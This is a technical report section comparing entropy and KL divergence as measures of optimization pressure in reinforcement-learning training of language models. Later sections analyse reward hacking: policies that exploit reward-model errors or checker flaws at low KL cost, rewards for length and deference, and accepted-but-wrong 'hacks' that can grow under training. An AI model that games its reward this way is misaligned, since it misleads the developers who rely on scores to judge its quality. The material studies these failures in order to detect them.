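Entropy can fall even when there is nothing to optimize. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each response earns a reward of 0 or 1. Every policy then has an expected reward of 0.5, so training cannot raise it. In this case, the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy on average.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that entropy changed under random rewards. They attribute the change mainly to clipping, which the covariance formula leaves out, and conclude that clipping makes the policy more deterministic. The formula by Park and colleagues similarly links the change to clipping, because under random rewards its first part disappears and only the effects of the two clipping limits remain.

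These effects may not cancel, because equal upper and lower limits are different distances away in log-probability. With both limits at 0.2, a rare token's log-probability has to rise by 0.18 to reach the upper limit but fall by 0.22 to reach the lower one. Random updates should therefore reach the upper limit more often, and entropy should fall.

As a control, a developer could repeat a run with the same settings but coin-flip rewards. Any fall in entropy in that run must come from something other than optimization for reward. This gives only a rough correction, because real rewards also change how often tokens reach the limits.

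Accuracy can rise under random rewards too. Chen and colleagues recount that *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found large gains on MATH500 in Qwen mathematics models, but not in several other model families. One suspected cause was that the Qwen models had seen the test problems during earlier training, and random rewards only strengthened the answers they had memorized. Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gain and sometimes a loss. Chen and colleagues also saw gains in Llama and QwQ models, which can't be explained by the Qwen models having memorized test problems.

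Researchers disagree about whether falling entropy produces these gains. Park and colleagues regard it as the consistent cause. Chen and colleagues found that lower entropy alone doesn't guarantee improvement, and they argue that stronger models gain because they produce fewer wrong answers for the random reward to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show how much the effect of random rewards depends on the starting model. They applied random rewards to successive checkpoints from the original training of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and tested the resulting models on synthetic arithmetic problems. At the end of the main phase of the original training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 79.5 points for correct rewards. After a small amount of further training on more selective data, random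 rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting level of 13.5%. Half of the eight runs produced nearly all of this gain. Across twelve checkpoints from that later phase, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

Mao and colleagues also trained two of these checkpoints on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average, 4.5 points versus 0.6 with one set of responses and 13.7 versus 2.9 with the other. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain the difference. Some models evidently have abilities that almost any further training on a suitable task can bring out. So a fall in entropy together with a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned from its reward.

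### Training for confidence

Developers can also train a model directly to lower its entropy, without checking whether its answers are correct. Chen and colleagues cite two groups that did this and reported substantial gains in accuracy. Petrenko and colleagues say such gains come from sharpening the model's preferences, which were already mostly right. They add that sharpening can help a model's first attempt but lowers pass@k, because it removes less likely correct answers.

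Entropy can't be used to distinguish useful sharpening from harmful sharpening, because the same fall in entropy can accompany a rise or a fall in accuracy. Suppose a model gives four answers to a question with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 makes the distribution sharper. Doing this twice lowers answer entropy from 1.28 to 0.73 nats. Accuracy on the question rises from 40% to 72% if the most common answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 23% if the second most common answer is correct.

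If sharpening continued, the model would eventually give only its most common answer to each question. Its accuracy could then not exceed the share of questions for which that answer was right at the start. In Jin and colleagues' runs, adding a small entropy penalty to the ordinary reward also made the model more overconfident than GRPO alone did.

### Comparing entropy between runs

Token entropy fails the specificity test because clipping can lower it even when no policy can increase the reward. It passes the comparability test only for runs that share the same starting model, prompts, clipping limits, updates per batch, batch size and numerical format. Developers should therefore record these settings with the entropy curve, including the precision of the log-probabilities, which a software library may set by default.

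| Influence | Effect on token entropy | Change in reward or task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | Rises instead of falling | Accuracy 1 point lower, pass@64 2.5 points higher |
| Tightening the lower clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.12 | Falls slightly less | Accuracy 2.8 points lower |
| Removing clipping | Falls less | Almost no change in accuracy |
| Making four updates per batch instead of one | Moves faster in its existing direction | Training reward higher; test accuracy up by less than 1 point for Qwen, down by 4.7 for Llama |
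| Learning only from better responses | Falls almost to zero | Accuracy about doubles from its starting level |
| Learning only from worse responses | Rises | Accuracy about doubles from its starting level |
| Training on 616 problems instead of about 17,000 | Falls further | Accuracy 1 point higher or 2.9 points lower, depending on the problems |
| Correcting numerical precision under DAPO | Rises instead of collapsing | Performance improves |
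| Giving random rewards with standard clipping | Falls | Expected reward cannot change; accuracy rises in some models and falls in others |
| Training for low entropy | Falls by design | Accuracy can rise while pass@k falls |

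## Entropy compared with KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence was a candidate for an optimization budget before entropy was. It equals the fall in entropy plus a term that depends on how likely the trained policy's responses were under the starting model.

### How the two measures are related

Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = −Σ π(y) log π₀(y) − H(π),

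where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the starting model and H(π) is the trained policy's entropy. The first term is the *cross-entropy* of the trained policy against the starting model. It is large when the trained policy often writes text that was unlikely under the starting model.

Before training, the cross-entropy equals the entropy and the KL divergence is zero. At any later point, therefore,

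KL divergence = fall in entropy + rise in cross-entropy.

A fall in entropy equals the KL divergence only if the cross-entropy hasn't changed. This is guaranteed only when the starting model is uniform, giving each of N responses equal probability. The cross-entropy is then log N for every policy, so KL = log N − H and either measure determines the other. With any other starting model, two policies can have the same entropy but different KL divergences. Language models are far from uniform. A uniform choice among 100,000 tokens would have an entropy of 11.5 nats, while the models in the earlier sections started at around half a nat or less.

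The identity holds for complete responses and for the next-token distribution at each position. KL divergence follows the same chain rule as entropy, so the total for a response is the expected sum over its positions. A change in response length can therefore distort a per-token average of either measure.

### How each measure changes with pressure

Suppose developers want the policy with the highest expected reward after subtracting 1/λ times the KL divergence. This problem has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe as the common target of many training methods:

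π_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z(λ).

Here r(y) is the reward and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the policy is the starting model, and a larger λ shifts more probability to high-reward responses, so λ can stand for optimization pressure. The effect of raising λ on entropy and KL divergence can be derived in three steps.

1. The derivative of log Z is the average reward E[r] under π_λ. The average of any fixed function f(y) changes at the rate Cov(f, r), so the average reward itself changes at the rate Var(r).
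2. Since log(π_λ/π₀) = λr − log Z, the KL divergence is λE[r] − log Z. Its rate of change is E[r] + λVar(r) − E[r] = λVar(r).
3. The cross-entropy is the average of −log π₀, which changes at the rate −Cov(log π₀, r). Entropy is the cross-entropy minus the KL divergence, so it changes at the rate −Cov(log π₀, r) − λVar(r).

The KL divergence never falls as λ grows, because a variance cannot be negative. Entropy can rise at first if the reward favours responses that were unlikely under the starting model, which makes the covariance negative. Near λ = 0, the KL divergence grows as λ²Var(r)/2, while entropy usually changes in proportion to λ. Early in training, entropy can therefore change noticeably while the KL divergence is still close to zero.

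When the reward is pass-or-fail and the starting model succeeds with probability p, the KL divergence approaches log(1/p), which is Yudkowsky's measure of selection in nats instead of bits. The entropy approaches the entropy of the starting model's successful responses, which may be higher or lower than the entropy of all its responses.

In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) tested how well the formula for π_λ describes real training. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with a KL penalty on two simplified tasks, in which the model chose the next safety test to run or the next step in checking a physics solution. Each choice had a fixed reward. After each of eight rounds, they sampled 4,096 choices from every starting point to measure the probability of each choice.

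The formula's predictions of how each probability would change had correlations of 0.76 and 0.89 with the measured changes. Song and Zhu got this agreement by fitting the effective value of λ, which came out at about 30% of the value implied by the penalty. They attribute the shortfall to the limited number of training steps and samples. Entropy over the choices fell in later rounds as reward increased. In the safety-testing task, however, when they added large rewards that depended on the pair of current and next test, training still raised the average reward but no longer lowered entropy.

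### An example with four answers

Suppose a starting model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answers B, C and D 0.1 each. Its entropy is 0.94 nats. Training rewards one answer with 1 and the others with 0, so it multiplies the rewarded answer's odds by exp(λ).

| Rewarded answer | exp(λ) | Its probability after training | Cross-entropy (nats) | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
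| B | 7 | 0.44 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 0.38 |
| B | 14 | 0.61 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| B | 100 | 0.92 | 2.18 | 0.34 | 1.84 |
| A | 5.4 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| A | 100 | 0.996 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Rewarding B with a factor of 7 and rewarding A with a factor of 100 produce similar KL divergences, but entropy rises by 0.13 nats when B is rewarded and falls by 0.91 nats when A is. Policies with equal entropy can also have very different KL divergences. At an entropy of 0.34 nats, the KL divergence is 1.84 nats if B is the rewarded answer and only 0.16 nats if A is.

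When training rewards B, entropy peaks at 1.09 nats when B's probability reaches 0.34, the threshold exp(−H) from the theory of Wang, Xie and colleagues. When the factor reaches 14, B is six times as likely as at the start but entropy is back at its starting value, so a developer who logged only entropy would see no net change.

KL divergence does not measure λ directly either. A factor of 100 gives 1.84 nats for B and 0.33 for A, because the starting model already gave answer A most of the time, so favoring A requires less selection. Always answering B would require 2.30 nats, and always answering A would require 0.36.

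### Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling applies a known amount of selection, so its KL divergence gives developers a scale for judging other policies. To derive the formula, rank all the starting model's responses by reward and let u be the share that score no higher than a given response. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is

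log n − (n − 1)/n.

According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), the formula is exact when every response has a different reward, there are infinitely many possible responses, and the cumulative distribution of rewards is continuous and strictly increasing. Otherwise it is in general only an upper bound. Many earlier papers had used it as an equality, which Beirami and colleagues disproved with a model that gives two equally likely outputs. The KL divergence from that model cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

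If no two different responses have the same reward, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent responses are identical. If that probability is one in a million and n = 16, the formula is too high by less than 0.0005 nats. It should therefore be accurate for long responses scored by a reward model, as long as n isn't too large.

The formula works badly for pass-or-fail rewards because many responses share the top score. With ties broken at random, the KL divergence can't exceed log(1/p), where p is the starting model's chance of solving the problem. For a problem that the starting model solves one time in four, the limit is 1.39 nats, but the formula gives 3.62 nats at n = 100. In the four-answer example, the formula equates a KL divergence of 1.84 nats with about 16 samples, but choosing B as often as that policy does would take about 24.

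Entropy has no comparable formula, because the rank of a response does not determine how likely it was under the starting model. For the best of four samples in the same example, the formula's bound is 0.64 nats whichever answer earns the reward. Rewarding A gives a KL divergence of 0.32 nats and lowers entropy to 0.06 nats, while rewarding B gives a KL divergence of 0.22 nats and raises entropy to 1.09 nats, so n alone does not determine whether entropy rises or falls.

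The best-of-n policy also generally differs from π_λ. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) describes a case where the two are identical, with continuous outcomes and rewards that follow a suitably shifted exponential distribution. They are no longer identical when the outcomes are discrete.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, get closer by drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and adding one. For uniformly distributed rewards, this method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the π_λ policy's at the same average reward. Developers can therefore approximate a chosen level of pressure without training a model.

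### Logging the two measures

Logging entropy takes fewer computing resources than measuring KL divergence, which requires keeping the starting model in memory or loading it at intervals to score stored text.

KL divergence takes more resources to compute than entropy, but developers can use it to detect shifts that leave entropy unchanged, as in the earlier example where a probability of 0.97 moves from one token to another. Mao and colleagues point out that entropy doesn't show whether the likely responses are correct, and KL divergence doesn't show this either.

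KL divergence is also harder to estimate. The simplest estimate averages log(π/π₀) over sampled tokens or responses. It is correct on average, but individual values can be negative, although the true divergence cannot. A common alternative averages x − 1 − log x, where x = π₀/π. It is never negative and has the same expected value if the two models can produce the same responses. Its noise is low when the policies are close but can grow quickly as they move apart. In the four-answer example with A rewarded by a factor of 100, a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.30 nats under the simple estimate and 4.2 under the alternative, because a rare draw of B, C or D contributes 65 nats to the alternative.

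A system that stores the full next-token distributions of both models can instead calculate the exact KL divergence at each position, as it does for entropy. This removes the noise from sampling a single token at that position, though the result still depends on which responses the system sampled.

Mao and colleagues warn that implementing a KL penalty by differentiating the log-ratio on fixed sampled tokens does not generally give the gradient of the KL divergence. If the tokens come from the current policy, the expected gradient is zero because probabilities add up to 1. The penalty's logged value can then look plausible even though the penalty does not restrain the policy on average.

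Once the starting model has scored the samples, the cross-entropy requires no significant extra computation. When entropy falls, a falling cross-entropy means that the policy is concentrating on responses the starting model already favoured, while a rising cross-entropy means that it is settling on responses that used to be rare. Neither entropy nor KL divergence alone can distinguish these cases.

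Song and Zhu split the KL divergence between complete responses exactly into two parts, which helps isolate the changes unrelated to the reward that Gao and colleagues warned about. The first part compares how often the two models reach each outcome, and the second compares their distributions of wording among responses with the same outcome. If the reward depends only on the outcome, the π_λ policy leaves the wording distributions unchanged, so the second part is zero. In a real run, any change in these distributions increases the total KL divergence without raising the reward. For tasks with short answers, developers could sample both models and compare only their final answers. This would be the KL counterpart of answer entropy, although it needs many samples to capture rare answers.

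### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

The best evidence that KL divergence tracks a form of harm comes from *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of existing abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They varied the training settings and measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks.

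Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting at the same level of performance on the new task. The KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting under both methods. For the language models, a quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared possible predictors of forgetting in a smaller experiment. They trained a simple network to recognize whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and measured how much worse it became at classifying pictures of clothing. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies could be equally accurate. The table gives the share of variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve fitted to each predictor explained.

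| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence over the starting model's outputs, KL(π₀ ‖ π) | 96% |
| KL divergence over the trained model's outputs, KL(π ‖ π₀) | 93% |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 80% |
| Size of the change in weights, by three measures | 34–58% |
| Size of the change in internal activations, by two measures | 52–55% |

Their main predictor, KL(π₀ ‖ π), reverses the direction of the KL divergence used elsewhere in this report. It averages over the starting model's responses, so it is large when the trained policy rarely gives a response that used to be common. In the four-answer example, when the reward multiplies A's odds by 100, the divergence is 0.33 nats in the usual direction and 1.03 in the opposite one. As λ increases further, the usual measure levels off at 0.36 while the opposite one grows without limit. Shenfeld and colleagues call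 KL(π₀ ‖ π) "forward", while Mao and colleagues use that word for KL(π ‖ π₀), so the formula is needed to tell which direction a paper means.

Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy on the digit task with the smallest KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which supports the view that the size of the shift matters more than the training method.

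They also prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards and under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting model. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet these conditions. The earlier three-token example shows one way the result can fail. When two tokens are correct, an ordinary gradient step changes the ratio between their probabilities, but the closest successful policy would preserve it.

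*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker connection between KL divergence and forgetting, measured as lost performance on other tasks. Reinforcement learning again produced smaller KL divergences and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But across all models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Some models with a larger KL divergence forgot less. The estimates came from 100 examples each, so noise may have weakened the correlation.

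### Experiments that record both measures

Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test entropy as a predictor of forgetting, so their results don't show whether it works as well as KL divergence. No study appears to have compared the two directly as measures of optimization pressure. Such a study could train one model at several strengths, record both measures on fixed prompts, and test which better predicts lower quality or forgetting.

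The closest available comparison is in *ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which modifies GRPO to preserve a wider range of solutions by giving less weight to responses and tokens that the policy already strongly favours. In the run for which the paper reports both measures, entropy separated the two methods much more clearly than KL divergence did. Final entropy was 0.041 under GRPO and 0.164 under ReCo, while the KL divergences were on a similar scale.

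The difference in entropy accompanied a difference in how often the models could solve a problem within 64 attempts (pass@64). Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, ReCo's pass@64 was 3.1 points higher than GRPO's for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 3.6 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter one and 11.3 points higher for a Llama model. Park and colleagues also used the starting version of the smaller Qwen model to measure the likelihood of the trained model's correct responses. GRPO had shifted the model towards responses that were already likely under the starting version, which lowers the cross-entropy. When cross-entropy falls along with entropy, the KL divergence can stay small while the policy loses much of its variety.

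This is only weak evidence that entropy is the better measure. ReCo is designed to prevent concentration, so higher entropy is close to its intended effect. Both methods also used the same KL penalty where one applied, which may have kept their KL divergences similar.

### Limits of KL divergence as a safeguard

A policy can be overoptimized even if its KL divergence from the starting model is small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards that consist of true quality plus an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality.

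Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but occasionally gives a response whose reward is far too high. Suppose the probability that the error in the reward exceeds t is 1/t² under the starting model. If training raises the probability of an error above one million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, the average reward grows by at least 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. Entropy would hardly change either, because 99,999 of every 100,000 responses come from almost the same distribution as before.

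Kwa and colleagues prove a much more favorable result for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality. If quality has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty can reach any level of quality as the penalty weakens. They doubt that errors are independent in practice. And the heavy-tail theorem shows only that harmful policies exist, and training may never find them.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Across tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence but raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore don't seem to allow the low-KL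 exploit in the theorem, though future ones might. The exploit is impossible when rewards are bounded, as they are with pass-or-fail checks.

Even without heavy tails, KL divergence doesn't show where quality will peak. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under best-of-n and similar methods, average true quality changes direction at most once as selection grows stronger. Depending on how the proxy reward relates to true quality, that average can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. KL divergence rises in all four cases. Their method for finding the best setting needs examples scored with both the true reward and the proxy.

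A policy can also exploit a bounded reward with little KL divergence if the starting model already does so occasionally. If one in ten of the starting model's responses passes a check by exploiting a flaw in it, a policy that always uses the exploit can have a KL divergence of as little as 2.3 nats. Making a valid method reliable takes 9.2 nats if the starting model uses it in one response in 10,000. A KL limit loose enough to permit that improvement would also permit the exploit.

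## Preference training and reward hacking

The fourth test for an optimization budget is whether its measure changes along with the damage the budget is meant to prevent. In preference training, where a reward model scores the responses, two kinds of damage are common. Responses become less varied, and their quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Entropy tends to fall along with variety, but in one set of experiments on overoptimization, it rose in the runs where quality suffered and fell in the stable ones.

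### Reward models compared with checkers

When a checker provides the reward, GRPO stops learning from a prompt once every response passes. A reward model scores responses on a continuous scale, so different responses rarely get the same score. Because GRPO scales the advantages within each group, three responses with scores of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 get the same advantages (−1.22, 0 and 1.22) as three with scores of 0, 5 and 10. Training can therefore continue at full strength on differences that are too small to matter or that come only from the reward model's errors.

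Low entropy is therefore less likely to stop preference training, because even near-identical essays get slightly different scores.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe a reward model as compressing many human criteria into one number. The features that remain after compression tend to be easy to detect, such as length, a deferential tone and tidy formatting. A policy can add these features more easily than it can improve its reasoning, so the score can rise long after quality has stopped improving.

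### Loss of entropy and variety

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured entropy and variety in the same training runs. The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter open language model from the Pythia family. Tomihari first fine-tuned it on example responses to instructions, then trained it with GRPO and a KL penalty for six passes through a set of prompts. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, provided scores as a proxy for human judgment.

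Tomihari tracked the entropy of the first response token on 500 prompts. For a given model, this token is conditioned only on the prompt, so changes in response length or in earlier tokens can't affect its entropy. The entropy fell with every pass through the data. To measure variety, Tomihari sampled several responses to each prompt, converted them into vectors that represent meaning and style, and calculated the distances between pairs. Variety in both meaning and style decreased during training. Repeating the experiment with RLOO instead of GRPO gave similar results.

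Another test compared the best of N responses from the trained model with the best of N from its starting version. The trained model's lead shrank as N grew, so part of its higher reward came from making high-scoring responses that the starting version could already write more likely.

Tomihari explains the concentration by the way that one update affects many contexts. The model represents each context as a vector, φ, and its final layer turns that vector into logits. Suppose training gives token k a reward r in context c′. The part of the update that acts directly on the final layer changes the logits in another context c by

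η r (φ(c)·φ(c′)) (e_k − π(c′)),

where η is the learning rate and e_k is a vector with a 1 for token k and zeros elsewhere. If r and the dot product are both positive, token k gains more than any other token in context c, whether or not it fits there. The vectors for different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in the Pythia model, and no pair was below 0.25, so such updates spread widely. Since the model mostly samples tokens that it already favours, Tomihari argues, rewards tend to strengthen its existing preferences. This doesn't guarantee a fall in entropy, because a rare token that earns a reward spreads in the same way.

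Tomihari also split the training data by reward. After one pass of training, first-token entropy averaged 1.52 for the high-reward group and 2.44 for the low-reward group. Tomihari concludes that high-reward samples drive most of the decline. The comparison doesn't include either group's entropy before training, so some of the gap may already have existed.

Tomihari recounts an earlier finding by Kirk and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, that preference training improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of input but could greatly reduce diversity. In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) observed a similar loss in most of their comparisons. They trained four Qwen and Llama models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters each, on stored pairs of preferred and rejected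 responses, and measured variety in vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure.

Token entropy therefore usually falls when a model's outputs lose variety, as it also did when the wording of mathematical solutions became less varied in the runs of Jin and colleagues. First-token entropy is a narrower measure, because a model that learns to open every answer with the same word may still vary everything after it.

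These results can't show whether entropy tracks quality. Tomihari treated the reward model's score as the true quality, so the experiment had no separate measure of quality that could fall. Pan and colleagues also point out that two policies can have equal entropy and very different quality. A policy that chooses evenly among eight responses has an entropy of log 8, or 2.08 nats, whether all eight are good or four are bad.

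### Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the usual KL penalty. Since KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, a KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus. The bonus alone leaves out the cross-entropy term, which discourages text unlikely under the starting model.

Without that term, the policy that maximizes the reward plus α times the entropy is

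π(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any two responses with the same reward get the same probability, even if the starting model would almost never write one of them. Suppose 100 good summaries of a text have a reward of 1 and a billion incoherent strings have a reward of 0. With α at 0.1, the optimal policy writes an incoherent string 99.8% of the time. With a KL penalty of the same strength, and a starting model that writes such strings once in a million responses, the share is below one in ten billion. Real training starts from a coherent model and may never reach this optimum, but the bonus provides no force that would hold the policy back.

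Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize texts from the TL;DR dataset. They used RLOO for about one pass through the data and limited summaries to 53 tokens. In the runs with a bonus, the reward was

r(y) − (β/T) log π(y),

where r(y) is the reward model's score and T is the length of the summary. Dividing by length prevents the model from earning a larger bonus just by writing more. The bonus is β times the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, so its curve follows the low-memory estimate of token entropy described earlier. The researchers tried six values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, and compared these runs with runs that had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then judged the summaries against reference summaries. The share of comparisons that a model won is its win rate.

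| Model | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Overoptimized with every coefficient | Stable at 10⁻⁷, with a higher win rate than the starting model | Performed well |
| Pythia 2.8B | Overoptimized | Overoptimized at both 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, with no gain over the starting model | Stable and effective |
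| Pythia 6.9B | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable, with only a small KL divergence |

Setting the bonus coefficient to zero gave similar win rates for the smallest model at the lower learning rate, so the bonus does not explain why the stable runs were stable.

The entropy bonus decayed in stable runs and increased in overoptimized runs. A developer using a budget that limited the fall in entropy could therefore have stopped the stable runs and let the overoptimized ones continue.

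Tomihari's experiment fits this pattern. It used the same size of Pythia model as Çağatan and Akgün's study and the same learning rate, 10⁻⁷, but included a KL penalty. First-token entropy fell steadily. Çağatan and Akgün trained without the penalty and saw overoptimization. The two studies also used different tasks, data and reward models, so the penalty may not be the only reason their results differ.

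#### KL divergence in the same runs

KL divergence was not a reliable measure in every setting either. In well-tuned runs with a KL penalty, the divergence from the starting model grew at first and then rose only slowly. With an entropy bonus, it grew roughly linearly for the 1B and 6.9B models without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8B model was severely overoptimized at similar values. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of two sizes reached their best quality at almost the same divergence, but that result evidently doesn't extend to every setting.

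Çağatan and Akgün also measured the divergence between consecutive versions of the policy. It stayed bounded with a KL penalty, even in runs that eventually overoptimized because the penalty was too weak. With an entropy bonus, it kept increasing despite much lower learning rates, even in runs that looked healthy early on. The divergence therefore distinguished the two objectives more clearly than it distinguished good runs from bad ones. Tightening the clipping range to 0.0001 didn't stop the 2.8B model from drifting faster and faster until it overoptimized.

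#### Whether the bonus caused the failures

To test whether the entropy term itself was responsible, Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign, so that training rewarded low entropy. The 1B model then trained stably with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 at the learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where every entropy bonus had failed. With 0.05, its win rate was competitive with those of the KL-penalized runs. But no coefficient gave the 2.8B model a stable improvement. Small coefficients left its win rate at or below the starting model's, and larger ones led to overoptimization.

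The size of the entropy bonus suggests that the missing KL penalty caused much of the harm. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, average token entropy can't exceed 10.8 nats, so a coefficient of 0.01 can add at most about 0.11 to the reward, which the researchers had scaled to a standard deviation of about 1. Yet the 2.8B model collapsed with all six coefficients, including the smallest. When the coefficient is small, rising entropy is more plausibly a symptom of drift than its cause. With the largest coefficients, training directly rewards rising entropy, which makes the entropy curve harder to interpret as a warning.

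Çağatan and Akgün describe the link between rising entropy and overoptimization as a correlation. They ran each configuration once, so chance may explain why the middle-sized model did worst. All results come from one family of models and one summarization task, with a language model as the judge. They tried to add a dialogue dataset but could not reproduce the standard baselines on it. They report only one win rate for each online run, so readers cannot tell whether entropy began to rise before quality fell.

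### Why hacking can raise or lower entropy

Whether entropy falls or rises depends on how varied the exploit is compared with normal responses. As in the earlier split between successful and failed responses, the sequence entropy is the average of the entropies of the two kinds of response, weighted by how often each occurs, plus at most 0.69 nats for uncertainty about which kind will occur. Suppose normal responses have an entropy of 40 nats. If the exploit is a fixed template with an entropy of 10 nats, a policy that uses it half the time has an entropy of 25.7 nats. If the exploit is instead loosely connected text that the reward model overrates, with an entropy of 90 nats, the policy's entropy is 65.7 nats, though the loss of quality could be the same in both cases.

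Training on stored preferences can produce similar drift. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) uses neither a reward model nor a starting model for comparison. Its implied reward is the average log-probability of a response's tokens, and it trains the policy to make this reward higher for the preferred response in each pair than for the rejected one, by a fixed margin. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO's basic form follows from the maximum-entropy objective. Solving the optimal policy above for the reward gives r(y) = α log π(y) + α log Z. In the standard model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so Z cancels. SimPO also divides by length and adds the margin, neither of which follows from the theory.

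The SimPO loss depends on the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities, so it stays the same if both fall by the same amount. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair. Entropy would fall if it went to a few of them and could rise if it went to a great many. When Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1B model with SimPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the likelihood of the stored responses dropped extremely far and the model overoptimized with every margin they tried. SimPO worked much better at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

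Pan and colleagues also found high entropy alongside good results. One of their methods, which uses the basic loss without the division by length or the margin, increased variety compared with ordinary preference training in every setting they tested, and they report no loss of quality. Çağatan and Akgün suspect that stored data protects such methods because the responses stay close to what the starting model would write. In online training, the reward model also has to score whatever new text the policy starts to produce, so rising entropy is more worrying there than in training on a fixed dataset.

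### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Programmatic checkers can also reward incorrect responses, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call an accepted but incorrect response a hack. To simplify the analysis, they assume that the checker accepts every correct response. If p is the probability of acceptance and q is the share of accepted responses that are hacks, the probability of a correct response is p(1 − q).

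The expected reward is p, whatever the value of q, so it can't distinguish correct responses from hacks. Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 during training while q rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The average reward improves by 30 points, but the share of correct responses drops from 40% to 32%. At any moment, correctness declines when

p (dq/dt) > (1 − q) (dp/dt).

The left side is the rate at which accepted responses shift from correct ones to hacks, and the right side is the gain in correct responses from higher acceptance.

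Moya and colleagues derive when the hacked share grows under exact gradient training. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients, with respect to the weights, of the log-probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected responses. The hacked share grows if

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it grows as hacks become more common if the gradients are held fixed, so hacking can reinforce itself. If there are three possible responses, one of each kind, and each has its own logit, the condition reduces to 2q − 1 > 0. The hack then gains on the correct response only if it is already the more likely of the two.

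When responses share weights, the hacked share can grow from a lower starting level. In a simplified one-step task, correctness improved when the hacked share started at 0.1. When it started at 0.3, the hacked share grew, and correctness improved at first and then declined. When it started at 0.5, correctness fell throughout. Whether a checker is harmful can therefore depend on the starting model.

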